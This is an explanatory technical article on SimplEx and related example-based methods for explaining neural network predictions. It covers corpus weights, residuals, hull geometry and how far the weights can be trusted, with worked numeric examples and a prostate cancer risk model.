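# Explaining neural network decisions by decomposing them over training examples

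## Why explain a prediction with examples

Example-based methods explain a machine learning model's prediction by pointing to other cases, usually ones with known outcomes. In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) explained their risk model's prediction that a patient they named Joe would die of his prostate cancer. A doctor cannot follow the thousands of multiplications behind that prediction, but can ask which known patients the model represents as similar to Joe and what happened to them. The explanation used two such patients, giving a weight of 66% to Bill, who died of his prostate cancer, and 34% to Max, who survived.

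The percentages describe where the model's internal description of Joe lies in relation to its descriptions of Bill and Max. A 66% weight does not mean that Joe has a 66% chance of dying, or that Bill's record caused two thirds of the prediction. Understanding what the weights mean, and why they are relevant to the prediction, requires knowing a little about how the network is built.

### The network in two parts

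The network receives a patient's data as a list of numbers, the input x. In the prostate cancer model, the list has 26 entries, which encode the patient's age, the level of a blood marker called PSA, other illnesses, the treatment, and the grade and stage of the tumour. The first layer computes 200 weighted sums of these entries and replaces any negative results with zero. The second layer does the same with those 200 numbers to produce 50 new ones. These 50 numbers are the *latent representation* of the patient, written h = g(x), where g is the computation done by the two layers.

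The last layer, l, takes two weighted sums of the 50 numbers and adds a constant to each, producing one *output score* (or logit) for death and one for survival. The whole network is f = l ∘ g, which means "first g, then l". The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2 for death and 0 for survival become probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The methods in this field mostly explain the scores rather than the probabilities. This loses no information about the prediction, because anyone who has the scores can compute the probabilities.

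Most classifiers have this shape. Crabbé and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits that reduces an image of 784 pixels to 50 numbers and computes ten scores from them. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split their networks at the same place and point out that the first part can have any number of layers. The second part, l, is much smaller than the first. Judging by its layer sizes, the prostate cancer network has roughly 15,500 adjustable numbers, and only about a hundred of them belong to l.

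### Why the averaging happens inside the network

A weighted average multiplies each item by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Because f is not linear in x, a patient whose measurements lie halfway between two others' need not get a score halfway between theirs. So even if Joe's age, PSA level and tumour stage are a weighted average of Bill's and Max's, his score need not be the same weighted average of their scores.

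In a toy model, for example, age is the only input, the latent representation is a single number, h = max(0, age − 70), and the score for death is 0.2h − 1. A 60-year-old patient has h = 0 and a score of −1, and an 80-year-old has h = 10 and a score of 1. A 70-year-old is halfway between them in age but gets a score of −1, the same as the 60-year-old, instead of 0, the average of the two scores. The patient halfway between them in h is 75 years old, with h = 5 and a score of 0.

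Averages of latent representations do not have this problem, because only the linear step l remains. If h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ and the weights sum to one, then

l(h) = w₁l(h₁) + w₂l(h₂),

and the same holds for any number of examples. (The constant in the last layer comes through intact because the weights sum to one.) One set of weights therefore does two jobs: it rebuilds the representation, and it rebuilds the output scores. Crabbé and colleagues rest SimplEx, their method for finding such weights, on this property.

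The property has limits. Few patients are exact averages of others, so in practice the equation holds only approximately. It also applies to the scores but not to the probabilities computed from them. Suppose the score for death equals the score for survival for one patient and exceeds it by 4 for another. Their probabilities of death are 50% and 98%, which average to 74%, but a patient halfway between them in latent space has a difference of 2 and a probability of 88%. The most serious limit is that the weights don't explain g, which contains nearly all of the network. They show that Joe's 50 numbers resemble a blend of Bill's and Max's, but not why the network assigned those numbers to the three men.

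### Training and the corpus

The network's parameters are the numbers in g and l that training adjusts. The *training set* is the collection of examples used for this, each with its correct answer, or label. Crabbé and colleagues used 35,700 patients from an American cancer registry. The *loss* measures how bad the prediction is for one example. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true outcome. If a patient died, a predicted probability of death of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and one of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

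A *test example* is an input from outside the training set, such as Joe, whose prediction someone wants to examine. The prostate cancer model was right 85–86% of the time on 6,300 patients held back for testing, from data balanced between the two outcomes. That accuracy is respectable, but about one prediction in seven was wrong, and a doctor can't tell which ones from the predictions alone.

The *corpus* is the set of reference examples that an explanation draws on. It can be all or part of the training set, or a different set of examples. Crabbé and colleagues let the user choose the corpus because the training data may be unavailable and because a doctor may prefer an explanation in terms of patients they have treated. However, if Bill was the doctor's patient and his record was not in the training set, it did not influence the model, even though he can be an excellent comparison for Joe.

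### Features and examples

The more familiar way to explain a prediction is *feature attribution*, which scores the parts of the input. For Joe, it might show that his PSA level raised the score for death and his age hardly affected it. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) defines feature attribution as giving each feature a value so that the values add up to the prediction, and example attribution as giving each training example a weight so that the weighted labels add up to the prediction. This definition of example attribution is too narrow for the methods that matter here. SimplEx averages the output scores of the corpus examples and ignores their labels, and some other methods produce scores that do not add up to the prediction.

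Both approaches give incomplete explanations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses a picture of a zebra as an example. A feature attribution map may highlight the stripes without showing whether the network learned them from zebras or from some unrelated pattern in its training images. A method that traces the prediction to training images may identify an influential image without showing which region of it mattered. Likewise, a high score for PSA does not show Joe's doctor how earlier patients with similar levels fared. Bill's record shows how one such patient fared, but not whether Bill resembles Joe because of PSA, age or tumour stage.

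People who are shown similar examples without being told which shared feature mattered tend to guess. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) describes a viewer who sees two objects that are both red and round. The viewer may conclude that the colour matters when the model relies on the shape. The survey also reports user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. This is a risk as well as a benefit, because an explanation can convince a doctor and still lead them to the wrong reason.

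In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare methods that assign credit to input features, to training data and to internal components such as neurons. They find that the methods differ in what receives the credit but use the same techniques: changing something and watching the output, following gradients, and fitting a linear approximation.

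### Three questions with different answers

Methods that return similar-looking lists of examples can measure quite different things. As *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) notes, each method defines a relevant example in its own way and therefore selects examples differently. Users can clear up most of the confusion by deciding which of three questions they are asking.

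**What does the model represent as similar?** This is the doctor's question about Joe. Answering it requires only the latent representations of the test example and the corpus. Nearest-neighbour methods rank the corpus by distance from Joe, while SimplEx looks for a weighted average of corpus examples that comes close to him. Poché and colleagues warn that distances between raw inputs describe the data and reveal little about how the model works. In latent space, g can place patients with nearly the same measurements far apart and rather different patients close together.

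**What is the output score made of?** The aim here is to write the score for death as a sum in which every training example has a share. Yeh and colleagues prove that such a sum exists if training has settled at a suitable point and included a penalty on large weights in the last layer. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) get a similar sum by fitting a new linear model to the latent representations and splitting that model's scores instead. In both sums, a training patient's share can be positive or negative, so the patient can count for or against the prediction of death. An average can't show that a patient counts against the prediction, because its weights are non-negative.

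**What would change if an example had been absent from training?** Koh and Liang (2017) study this question for neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The direct method is to delete Bill from the training set, train again and compare the two predictions for Joe. The difference is the *leave-one-out effect*. Doing this for every patient in the prostate cancer data would take 35,700 training runs, so Koh and Liang estimate the effect from gradients, without retraining. Their usual measure is the change in the loss on the test example, which can't be computed without a label. *Interpretability of Neural Networks Latent Representations* (2024), Crabbé's doctoral thesis, points out this problem for many example-based methods. Nobody yet knows whether Joe will die, so the doctor would have to use the predicted outcome in place of the true one, or measure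 the change in the score instead.

A patient's weight in the average can differ greatly from his leave-one-out effect. If Bill came from the doctor's own files rather than the training set, he can have a weight of 66% while his leave-one-out effect is exactly zero. If he was in the training set together with several nearly identical patients, deleting him alone may change very little, because the others keep the parameters nearly the same. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the joint effect of related training examples can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A patient with a small weight can also have a large effect. Koh and Liang show for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, that examples with a high training loss have more influence, so a mislabelled patient can affect Joe's prediction more than a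 typical patient who resembles Joe more closely.

The right question depends on what the user wants to do. Joe's doctor wants comparable patients. An engineer who suspects that bad records caused a bad prediction wants to know how deleting them would change it. *Traceprop* (2026) lists current uses of data attribution, which include debugging, pricing and selecting data, copyright and privacy analysis, and machine unlearning (removing the effect of particular data from a trained model). For several of these uses, finding similar examples doesn't help. For instance, if someone asks a company to remove their record from a model, it doesn't help them to learn that another customer is similar.

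All three questions are older than deep learning. The question about removal comes from regression statistics, where, as Hammoudeh and Lowd recount, researchers in the 1970s studied how much a single outlier can change a fitted line. In a classic example they reproduce, the data follow y = 2x, but one stray point at x = 5 and y = 1.2 leaves the least-squares line almost at right angles to the true one. The question of what makes up a score comes from kernel methods, which make predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs through a similarity function. According to the original representer theorem, the best-fitting function of this kind is, under certain conditions, a weighted sum of those similarities. Yeh and colleagues extended the idea to the last layer of a deep network. The question about similarity comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence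 in which a system solves a new problem by retrieving similar past ones and adapting their solutions. Poché and colleagues credit Caruana and colleagues with connecting this tradition to neural networks by measuring the distance between cases in the last hidden layer, so that the retrieved cases reflect the model as well as the data.

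## How a test representation is rebuilt from a corpus

Crabbé and colleagues designed SimplEx partly as an alternative to methods that score each training example by the effect of removing it. They write that those scores help people judge what data are worth, but that it is unclear how to recombine them into the prediction. SimplEx instead weights the corpus examples so that the weighted average of their latent representations, the network's internal descriptions of them, matches the test example's latent representation exactly or closely.

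### From the corpus to the weights

The user begins by choosing a corpus of N examples and running each one through g, the part of the network before the last layer. This gives N latent representations, h₁ to h_N, which the user can store and reuse for every later test example. The test example goes through g in the same way and gives h. SimplEx then looks for the weights that solve this problem:

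minimise ‖h − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N)‖, where every weight is at least 0 and the weights sum to 1.

The double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two points. The weighted average nearest to h, written ĥ, is a *corpus decomposition* of h, and each w in it is a *corpus weight*. An example with a corpus weight near 1 reproduces ĥ almost by itself, while one with a weight near 0 contributes very little.

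With a corpus of two patients, the weighted averages of their representations form the straight line between them. Joe's blend of 66% Bill and 34% Max is about two thirds of the way from Max to Bill. With three patients the averages fill a triangle, and with 100 they fill a many-cornered solid in the 50-dimensional latent space. This region is the *corpus hull*. If h lies inside it, some weighted average equals h. If h lies outside, ĥ is the nearest point on the hull's surface, and the distance between h and ĥ is the *corpus residual*. A residual above zero is a sign that the corpus may not suit the case.

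The reconstruction can miss a test patient because the weights cannot be negative. If they could take either sign, 51 corpus patients would normally be enough to reproduce every point in a 50-dimensional space exactly, including points far from any patient in the corpus. Every test patient would then have a perfect match, so the match would not show whether the corpus contains comparable people.

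The search depends only on distances, so rotating the whole latent space leaves the weights unchanged. *Interpretability of Neural Networks Latent Representations* treats this as a property that any explanation of a latent space should have, since a rotation changes the 50 numbers but not the examples' positions relative to one another.

The last step applies l to ĥ. Because l is linear, the resulting score is a weighted sum of the corpus examples' scores, with the same weights used to build ĥ.

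### An example with three points

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the corpus has three examples: A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (1, 1). The test example lies at (0.8, 0.6), inside triangle ABC.

A and C have a first coordinate of 1 and B has 0, so the weights of A and C must add to 0.8. The weights sum to 1, which leaves 0.2 for B. B and C have a second coordinate of 1 and A has 0, so the weights of B and C must add to 0.6. C therefore gets 0.4, and A gets the remaining 0.4.

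Now suppose that the last layer computes the score for death as 2 × (first coordinate) − (second coordinate) + 2.

| Example | Latent representation | Corpus weight | Output score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Blend | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 | 3 | 3.0 |

The network gives the test example a score of 2 × 0.8 − 0.6 + 2 = 3, and the weighted scores add up to the same number.

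The weights depend on more than closeness. C is 0.45 away from the test point and A is 0.63 away, yet both get a weight of 0.4. If the triangle were a weightless plate with a mass at each corner, the corpus weights would be the masses that make it balance on the test point. C is the nearest corner, but its second coordinate is higher than the test point's, and A's weight brings the average back down.

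If the test point moves to (0.2, 0.4), it falls outside the triangle. The nearest point of the hull is (0.4, 0.6), on the edge between A and B, so A gets a weight of 0.4, B gets 0.6 and C gets 0.

### Scores instead of labels

None of these steps uses a label. The calculation needs only the latent representations of A, B and C and the scores that the network gives them, so the example above omits whether they lived or died. If A survived but the network gave him a high score for death, that wrong score still goes into the average, because the aim is to account for what the network computed. The doctor can look up the outcomes afterwards, and if the network was wrong about a patient with a large weight, that is a reason to be suspicious of the new prediction too.

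The test example needs no label either, and Crabbé's thesis gives this as the reason for introducing SimplEx. Crabbé's later code library, lfxai, requires a loss function for influence functions and TracIn, two methods for tracing predictions to training data, but makes it optional for SimplEx and nearest neighbours. In the *SimplEx* code package, Crabbé explains ten handwritten digits with a corpus of 100 and discards all the labels before computing anything.

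### How the algorithm finds the weights

An ordinary gradient method would run into trouble with the two conditions on the weights, because a step that lowers the error can also push a weight below zero. Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary Material*, avoid this with the softmax, the function that also turns output scores into probabilities. Each corpus example gets a *pre-weight*, which can be any number at all. The softmax turns the N pre-weights into N positive weights that sum to one. The algorithm is a short loop:

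1. Set every pre-weight to zero.
2. Apply the softmax to get the weights.
3. Compute the weighted average of the corpus representations, subtract it from h, square the difference in each coordinate and add up the squares.
4. Adjust the pre-weights to make this squared error smaller.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then return the weights and the remaining distance.

Step 4 uses Adam with its default settings, including a learning rate of 0.001. Adam is a common refinement of gradient descent that sets a separate step size for each number, based on a running record of that number's past gradients.

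In the three-point example, the loop starts with weights of one third each, which give an average of (0.67, 0.67) and a squared error of about 0.022. The gradient shows that the error falls if A gains weight and B loses it, so the first step raises A's pre-weight by about 0.001 and lowers B's by the same amount. The correct weight for A is twice that for B, so A's pre-weight must exceed B's by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), which takes several hundred steps at this pace.

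Fitting the weights takes longer with a large corpus. Suppose five digits out of 1,000 should share 99% of the weight equally, and the other 995 should share the last 1%. The pre-weights of the five must exceed those of the rest by almost 10, which takes thousands of steps at the same pace. The published loop has no rule for when to stop, and stopping too early leaves the weights too even. The explanation will then seem to draw on many examples when a few would be enough.

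Crabbé and colleagues describe the loop as a standard one for a convex problem. In a convex problem, the error surface is shaped like a bowl, so any point that is lowest among its neighbours is lowest overall. The problem is convex in the weights, because the squared error is convex in them and the permitted weights form a convex set, but not in the pre-weights, which are the numbers that Adam adjusts. However large the pre-weights become, the average stays inside the hull, so the error can never exceed the squared distance to the farthest corpus example. A convex function of unrestricted numbers can't have an upper limit like that unless it is constant.

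The softmax makes the problem non-convex but creates no false solutions, because at any finite pre-weights where the gradient is zero, the weights are already the best ones. It does create flat regions. The gradient for each pre-weight contains the example's current weight as a factor, so an example whose weight has fallen close to zero recovers very slowly, even if it turns out to be useful. Starting with equal weights avoids beginning in such a region. The softmax also never returns an exact zero, so "zero" weights in SimplEx are only very small. Solvers for constrained least-squares problems can work on the weights directly and return exact zeros.

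### Limiting the explanation to a few examples

A doctor can't study 100 patients for every prediction, so Crabbé and colleagues also provide a way to limit the number of contributing examples to K. The limit needs to be part of the search, because the remaining weights have to readjust when an example drops out. Keeping the K largest weights and rescaling them to sum to one gives a worse match than necessary. In the three-point example with K = 2, this would drop B and give A and C weights of 0.5 each. The weighted average is (1, 0.5), which misses the test point by 0.22. Weights of 0.4 for A and 0.6 for C give (1, 0.6), which misses by 0.20.

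The usual way to suppress small contributions is an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute values of all the numbers to the error. Penalising all the weights this way would have no effect, because they always sum to one, so Crabbé and colleagues penalise only the N − K smallest entries. They say this makes the smallest *weights* vanish, but their printed formula penalises the *pre-weights*.

Pre-weights and weights are not interchangeable, because a pre-weight of zero does not produce a weight of zero. In the three-point example, pre-weights of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and 0.69 for C give exactly the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With K = 2, the printed penalty depends only on the smallest pre-weight, which is B's. Since B's pre-weight is already zero, the penalty is zero too, and all three examples stay in the explanation. In a larger corpus, the printed penalty pulls the small pre-weights towards a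 common value, and the weights of those examples become negligible only if the other pre-weights grow much larger. A penalty on the smallest weights after the softmax would have the effect that the text describes, so a new implementation of SimplEx should use that penalty instead.

Limiting K makes the problem harder in another way. There are about 75 million ways to choose five patients out of 100, and a penalty on the smallest weights is not convex, even as a function of the weights, so the loop may find a good set of five rather than the best one. But the limit is optional. The digit example in Crabbé's package sets the penalty's coefficient to zero, and the function that computes SimplEx weights in lfxai has no setting for K.

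### How closely the averages match

This method is useful only if the averages come close to real test examples. Crabbé and colleagues measured how close they come on two networks. For the prostate cancer model, they drew a corpus of 100 patients at random from the training set and used it to rebuild the representations of patients from the test set. The second network classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. It was a convolutional network, which scans each image with small filters. Sorting images into ten digits is more complex than predicting one of two outcomes, so they used a corpus of 1,000 images. They ran both experiments ten times, training a new network and drawing a new corpus each time.

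Their measure of fit is R², which compares the errors of a method with the errors of a crude guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖² over the test examples) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖² over the test examples).

Here h̄ is the average representation of the test examples. A perfect method scores 1. A method that is no better than giving every patient this average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Crabbé and colleagues compute a second R² the same way for the output scores.

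The SimplEx paper compares its method with two simpler ones, both of which average the K corpus examples nearest to h in latent space. One weights them equally, and the other weights each in inverse proportion to its distance from h. In the three-point example with K = 3, the equal average is 0.15 from the test point and the distance-weighted average is 0.08 from it, while SimplEx reproduces the point exactly. Another baseline, based on Yeh and colleagues' representer theorem, reproduced the output scores very poorly, partly because the theorem requires the whole training set, not just a corpus.

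SimplEx gave the closest match on both datasets, with R² near 1 for both the representations and the scores. Its fit improved as K rose and levelled off at about K = 5. The fit of the neighbour averages peaked at a small K, which Crabbé and colleagues put at 7 for the prostate cancer data, and then got steadily worse. SimplEx also varied less from run to run, particularly with the small corpus of patients.

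The neighbour averages get worse as K grows because they must include all K nearest examples, whether or not each one helps. SimplEx can give an unhelpful example almost no weight, so a larger K does no harm. The plots go up to K = 50, half of the patient corpus. At K = 100, the equal average would be the same point for every patient, so the explanation would no longer depend on the patient. To get the best results from neighbour averages, the user would have to choose K separately for each patient.

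SimplEx's lead in latent space is unsurprising, though, because SimplEx looks for the point of the corpus hull nearest to h, and every neighbour average is also a point of that hull. If the search succeeds, SimplEx must fit at least as well as any of those averages. The R² near 1 is more informative. It shows that the network's representations of 100 random patients can be combined to nearly reproduce its representations of thousands of others, which the method doesn't guarantee.

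In a 50-dimensional space, an exact match can require as many as 51 examples. About five are enough here, which makes the explanations easier to read and suggests that the representations vary along far fewer than 50 independent directions, at least within the groups of examples that the network treats as similar.

Crabbé and colleagues found that the scores were generally easier to match than the representations. The last layer reduces 50 numbers to two or ten, which removes many differences between representations. In the three-point example, the points (0.8, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8) both get a score of 3, although they are 0.22 apart. Blending a patient who has a higher score for death with one who has a lower score can exactly match the score of any patient in between, however little the three have in common. A match in the scores alone is therefore weak evidence that the chosen patients explain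 the prediction, and a close fit in latent space is better evidence.

Two features of the experiment limit how far these results apply elsewhere. The corpus and the test examples came from the same data, so the experiment doesn't show how well a corpus from one hospital would represent patients from another. Crabbé and colleagues also trained the networks with a penalty on large parameters, because their comparison with the representer theorem required one. The digit network was right 94–96% of the time with the penalty and more than 99% without it. A developer who didn't need that comparison would have used the more accurate network, and these results don't show how well a corpus can rebuild that network's representations.

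### Fit, accuracy and cause

A close match means that the explanation is faithful in the sense that the last layer would produce nearly the same scores if the doctor replaced Joe's representation with the blend of Bill and Max. It does not show whether those scores are right, because SimplEx reconstructs mistaken and correct scores in the same way.

A close match also doesn't show that the corpus examples caused the prediction. Bill could have a weight of 66% even if he was never in the training set. In the precision experiment, all 100 corpus patients came from the training set, but so did 35,600 others, who also helped set the parameters of g and l. Those others received no weight only because the random draw left them out. The ten runs used ten different draws, and the fit was good each time. The weights therefore don't measure responsibility for a prediction, since a new draw would give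 them to a different set of patients even if the network stayed exactly the same.

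## How far the corpus weights can be trusted

SimplEx gives every test example a set of weights that add up to 100%, even when no blend of corpus members can match the example. A doctor who reads "66% Bill, 34% Max" therefore can't tell how closely the blend matches Joe, the test patient, or whether a different set of patients would have matched him equally well.

### The residual and the error in the scores

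The distance between Joe and his blend is the corpus residual, r = ‖h − ĥ‖. Crabbé and colleagues prove that it limits how wrong the blend's output scores can be:

‖l(h) − l(ĥ)‖ ≤ ‖l‖ × r.

Here ‖l‖ is the *operator norm* of the last layer, the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. The bound holds because l is linear, so the difference between the two sets of scores equals the last layer's weights applied to h − ĥ (the constants cancel). The vector h − ĥ has length r, and the weights can lengthen it by a factor of at most ‖l‖.

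In the three-point corpus from the previous section, A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (1, 1), and the score for death is 2 × (first coordinate) − (second coordinate) + 2. A test example at (1.3, 0.5) lies outside the triangle. The nearest point of the hull is (1, 0.5), halfway between A and C, so the residual is 0.3. The network scores the test example 4.1 and the blend 3.5, an error of 0.6. For a single score, the operator norm is the length of the weight vector (2, −1), which is √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.24, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.67.

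The bound is a worst case, because some differences between representations don't change the scores. But even a modest error can change the prediction when two scores are close. If the score for survival were 3.8 for everyone, the network would predict death for the example at (1.3, 0.5), while the example's blend would yield a prediction of survival.

Anyone who can compute ĥ can find such a case without the bound, by computing the scores for ĥ and comparing them with the real ones. The bound is useful because it guarantees that a small residual never comes with a large error in the scores. What counts as small depends on the network. Doubling every latent representation and halving the last layer's weights would leave all the scores unchanged but double every residual. A residual of 0.3 therefore means little until the user compares it with the residuals of familiar examples.

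### Finding unfamiliar inputs

Crabbé and colleagues made this comparison with a risk model trained only on American patients. They mixed 100 new American patients with 100 British ones, computed each patient's residual against an American corpus, and sorted all 200 from the largest residual to the smallest. The British patients were generally older and at earlier clinical stages. If the residual didn't help distinguish the two groups, about half of the first 100 patients would be British, and a perfect ranking would put all the British patients first. SimplEx came closer to the perfect ranking than the nearest-neighbour averages, but no method reached it, because some of the Americans resembled British patients.

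The supplement describes two more tests of the same kind. In one, a network that had learned to read digits was given 100 digits mixed with 100 handwritten letters, which were the unfamiliar inputs. The residuals separated the letters from the digits, but the neighbour averages did about as well. The other test used artificial time series in which each value was 0.7 times the previous value plus 0.25 times the one before that, plus noise. Changing 0.7 to −0.7 produced series that oscillate. SimplEx was the best at finding the oscillating series in a mix of 1,000 of each type.

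These tests show that the residual can separate two sources of data, but not that patients with large residuals are the ones whose predictions are wrong, which is what a doctor would want to know. The tests also don't compare the residual with the raw inputs. The supplement gives a PSA range of 8–21 for the British patients and 5–11 for the Americans, so sorting the patients by PSA alone might have found many of the British ones.

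### Most test examples lie outside the hull

The residual is exactly zero only when the test example lies in the corpus hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this almost never happens with high-dimensional data. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to fall inside the hull of N earlier points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certain to fall outside if N is below it. For the 50 dimensions of the SimplEx experiments, this threshold is about 670,000 points, far more than even the full training sets of 35,700 patients and 60,000 digits.

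Latent representations don't fill a ball evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. ResNet-18 represents each image as 512 numbers, and they randomly chose 10, 20 or 30 of these and counted the test images that fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | Training images | Inside, 10 dimensions | Inside, 20 dimensions | Inside, 30 dimensions |
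|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR photographs | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

In 30 dimensions, the formula for the ball requires only about 1,100 points, but a million photographs enclosed just 1% of the test images. The figure of 670,000 points for 50 dimensions is therefore probably too low for representations that spread out in all 50.

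Many representations don't spread out that far, which is the main point of Bonnasse-Gahot's *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022). Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers with 128 numbers in the last hidden layer, then trained an autoencoder to compress those numbers and restore them. Compressing them to eight numbers, or even four, did not reduce the classifiers' accuracy. In the compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

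However, this reply doesn't make SimplEx's residuals zero. The autoencoder can follow curved surfaces, but SimplEx's hull is built from straight lines in the original latent space, where the last layer is linear. For example, one number is enough to describe each point on a circle, but no point on the circle lies in the hull of other points on it. Bonnasse-Gahot accepts that most test images lie outside the hull in the original space. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports significant extrapolation in a feature space of 64 dimensions, about the size of the layers that SimplEx explained.

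A point can lie outside the hull and still be very near it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares real images with images whose pixels have been shuffled at random. Both kinds fall outside the hull of their training sets, but the real ones are much closer to it. SimplEx's close fit in the precision experiments suggests the same for latent space, where most test patients are probably a short way outside the hull. A residual above zero would then be normal and little reason for alarm. A better test is to compute the residuals of a few hundred patients who come from the same source as the corpus but aren't in it, and see whether Joe's residual would be unusual among them.

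### Small residuals without a close match

Johl got the opposite of the British result in *Quantifying a Global Measure of Confidence Using the Simplex Method*. In this unpublished test, the network was trained to tell handwritten ones from zeros and had only two neurons in its last hidden layer. The zeros lay along one axis of the latent space and the ones along the other. Twos, which were not in its training data, landed between the two axes and had *smaller* residuals than the ones and zeros. A network trained on images of lung tissue and tested on colon tissue behaved in much the same way.

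Much of this happens because the hull contains every blend of zeros and ones, including places where no training digit lies, and an unfamiliar input can land there. The search may have added to the effect, because it starts from the average of the corpus and, if it stops early, leaves larger errors for examples far from that average. The three-point corpus has the same weakness. A test example at (0.5, 0.5) has a residual of zero, although A, B and C are all 0.71 away from it. The example at (1.3, 0.5) has a larger residual, 0.3, even though it is only 0.58 away from A and C.

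Distance to individual training examples seems to predict errors better than hull membership does. Bonnasse-Gahot compared how well the two predicted correct classification in a 16-dimensional compressed space, where about half of the test images fell inside the hull. Distance to the nearest training image was the better predictor in most of the networks. Images inside the hull but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified, and images just outside it but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. A SimplEx explanation should therefore report how far each contributing patient is from Joe, alongside the residual.

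Neither distance helps if g has already discarded the difference between a familiar input and an unfamiliar one. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this mapping of both inputs to the same place as *feature collapse*. In the toy model with h = max(0, age − 70), everyone under 70 gets h = 0, so a ten-year-old has a residual of zero if the corpus contains a 60-year-old. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) shows that constraining the feature space during training can keep unfamiliar images apart from familiar ones. SimplEx can't add such a constraint because it explains networks that are already trained.

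Large residuals can also mislead. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) looks for outliers among latent representations and finds that a model can still perform its task on some of them. An unusual patient is a reason to check the prediction, but the prediction may still be right.

### When different weights fit equally well

Crabbé and colleagues show that corpus weights are not always unique, using a counterexample of the following form. Suppose the corpus also contains Tom, whose latent representation is exactly halfway between Bill's and Max's. A blend of 32% Bill and 68% Tom then gives the same point as 66% Bill and 34% Max, and so does any mixture of these two blends.

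The output scores add up to the same total in every answer because l is linear, but the share of the weight on patients who died can differ. Bill died and Max survived, so the first answer gives 66% of the weight to patients who died. If Tom survived, the second answer gives only 32% to patients who died. Both answers are equally faithful to the network, but a doctor would probably read them very differently.

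Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique for every point in the hull if the corpus representations are *affinely independent*, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others with coefficients that sum to one, even if negative coefficients are allowed. If two sets of weights gave the same point, the differences between them would sum to zero, and so would the representations weighted by those differences. Affine independence allows this only if every difference is zero, so the two sets must be the same.

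A d-dimensional space can contain at most d + 1 affinely independent points. In the published experiments d was 50, so a corpus could meet the condition only if it had at most 51 members. The corpora contained 100 patients and 1,000 digits, so neither could meet the condition.

### Unique weights outside the hull

The condition guarantees unique weights for every point in the hull, but a particular test example can have unique weights without it. The reason comes from work on *synthetic control*, an economics method that solves the same geometric problem. To estimate what would have happened in California without its 1988 tobacco-control programme, economists approximate California with a weighted average of other states, again using non-negative weights that sum to one. Abadie and Shang (2026), in *Synthetic Control*, explain that the weights are normally unique when California lies outside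 the hull of the other states.

The nearest point is then on the hull's surface. Unless some examples line up in a special way, each flat piece of that surface is a *simplex*: a line segment, a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions. The corners of a simplex are affinely independent, so each point on it has only one set of weights, and examples elsewhere in the hull can't contribute. Deep inside the hull, many groups of examples can surround the same point, so it can have many sets of weights.

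Adding a fourth example, D at (0.2, 0.2), to the three-point corpus shows both cases. The point (0.8, 0.6) lies inside the hull. Its old weights of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C still reproduce it exactly, but so do weights of 0.2 for A, 0.55 for C and 0.25 for D, which leave out B. For the example at (1.3, 0.5), the nearest point in the hull is still (1, 0.5), on the edge between A and C, and the only possible weights are still 0.5 for each.

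So if most test patients lie outside the hull, most of them have a unique set of best weights, even with a corpus of 1,000. The ambiguous cases are the ones with a perfect match. Abadie and Shang, following an earlier proposal by Abadie and L'Hour, choose the exact match whose members are individually closest to the target, by minimising the sum of each weight times that member's squared distance from the target. For (0.8, 0.6), this sum is 0.40 for the blend of A, B and C and 0.32 for the blend of A, C and D, so the rule selects the second. SimplEx has no such rule, so which exact match it returns depends on where its search starts and when it stops.

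Even unique weights depend on how one measures distance. The point (0.2, 0.4) lies outside the original triangle, and its weights were 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. Doubling the first coordinate of every representation and halving the last layer's weight on it leaves all the scores the same, but the nearest point moves, and the weights become 0.28 for A and 0.72 for B. In a network with the usual hidden units, which replace negative values with zero, any unit can be rescaled this way. Two networks that give identical predictions for every patient can therefore produce different explanations.

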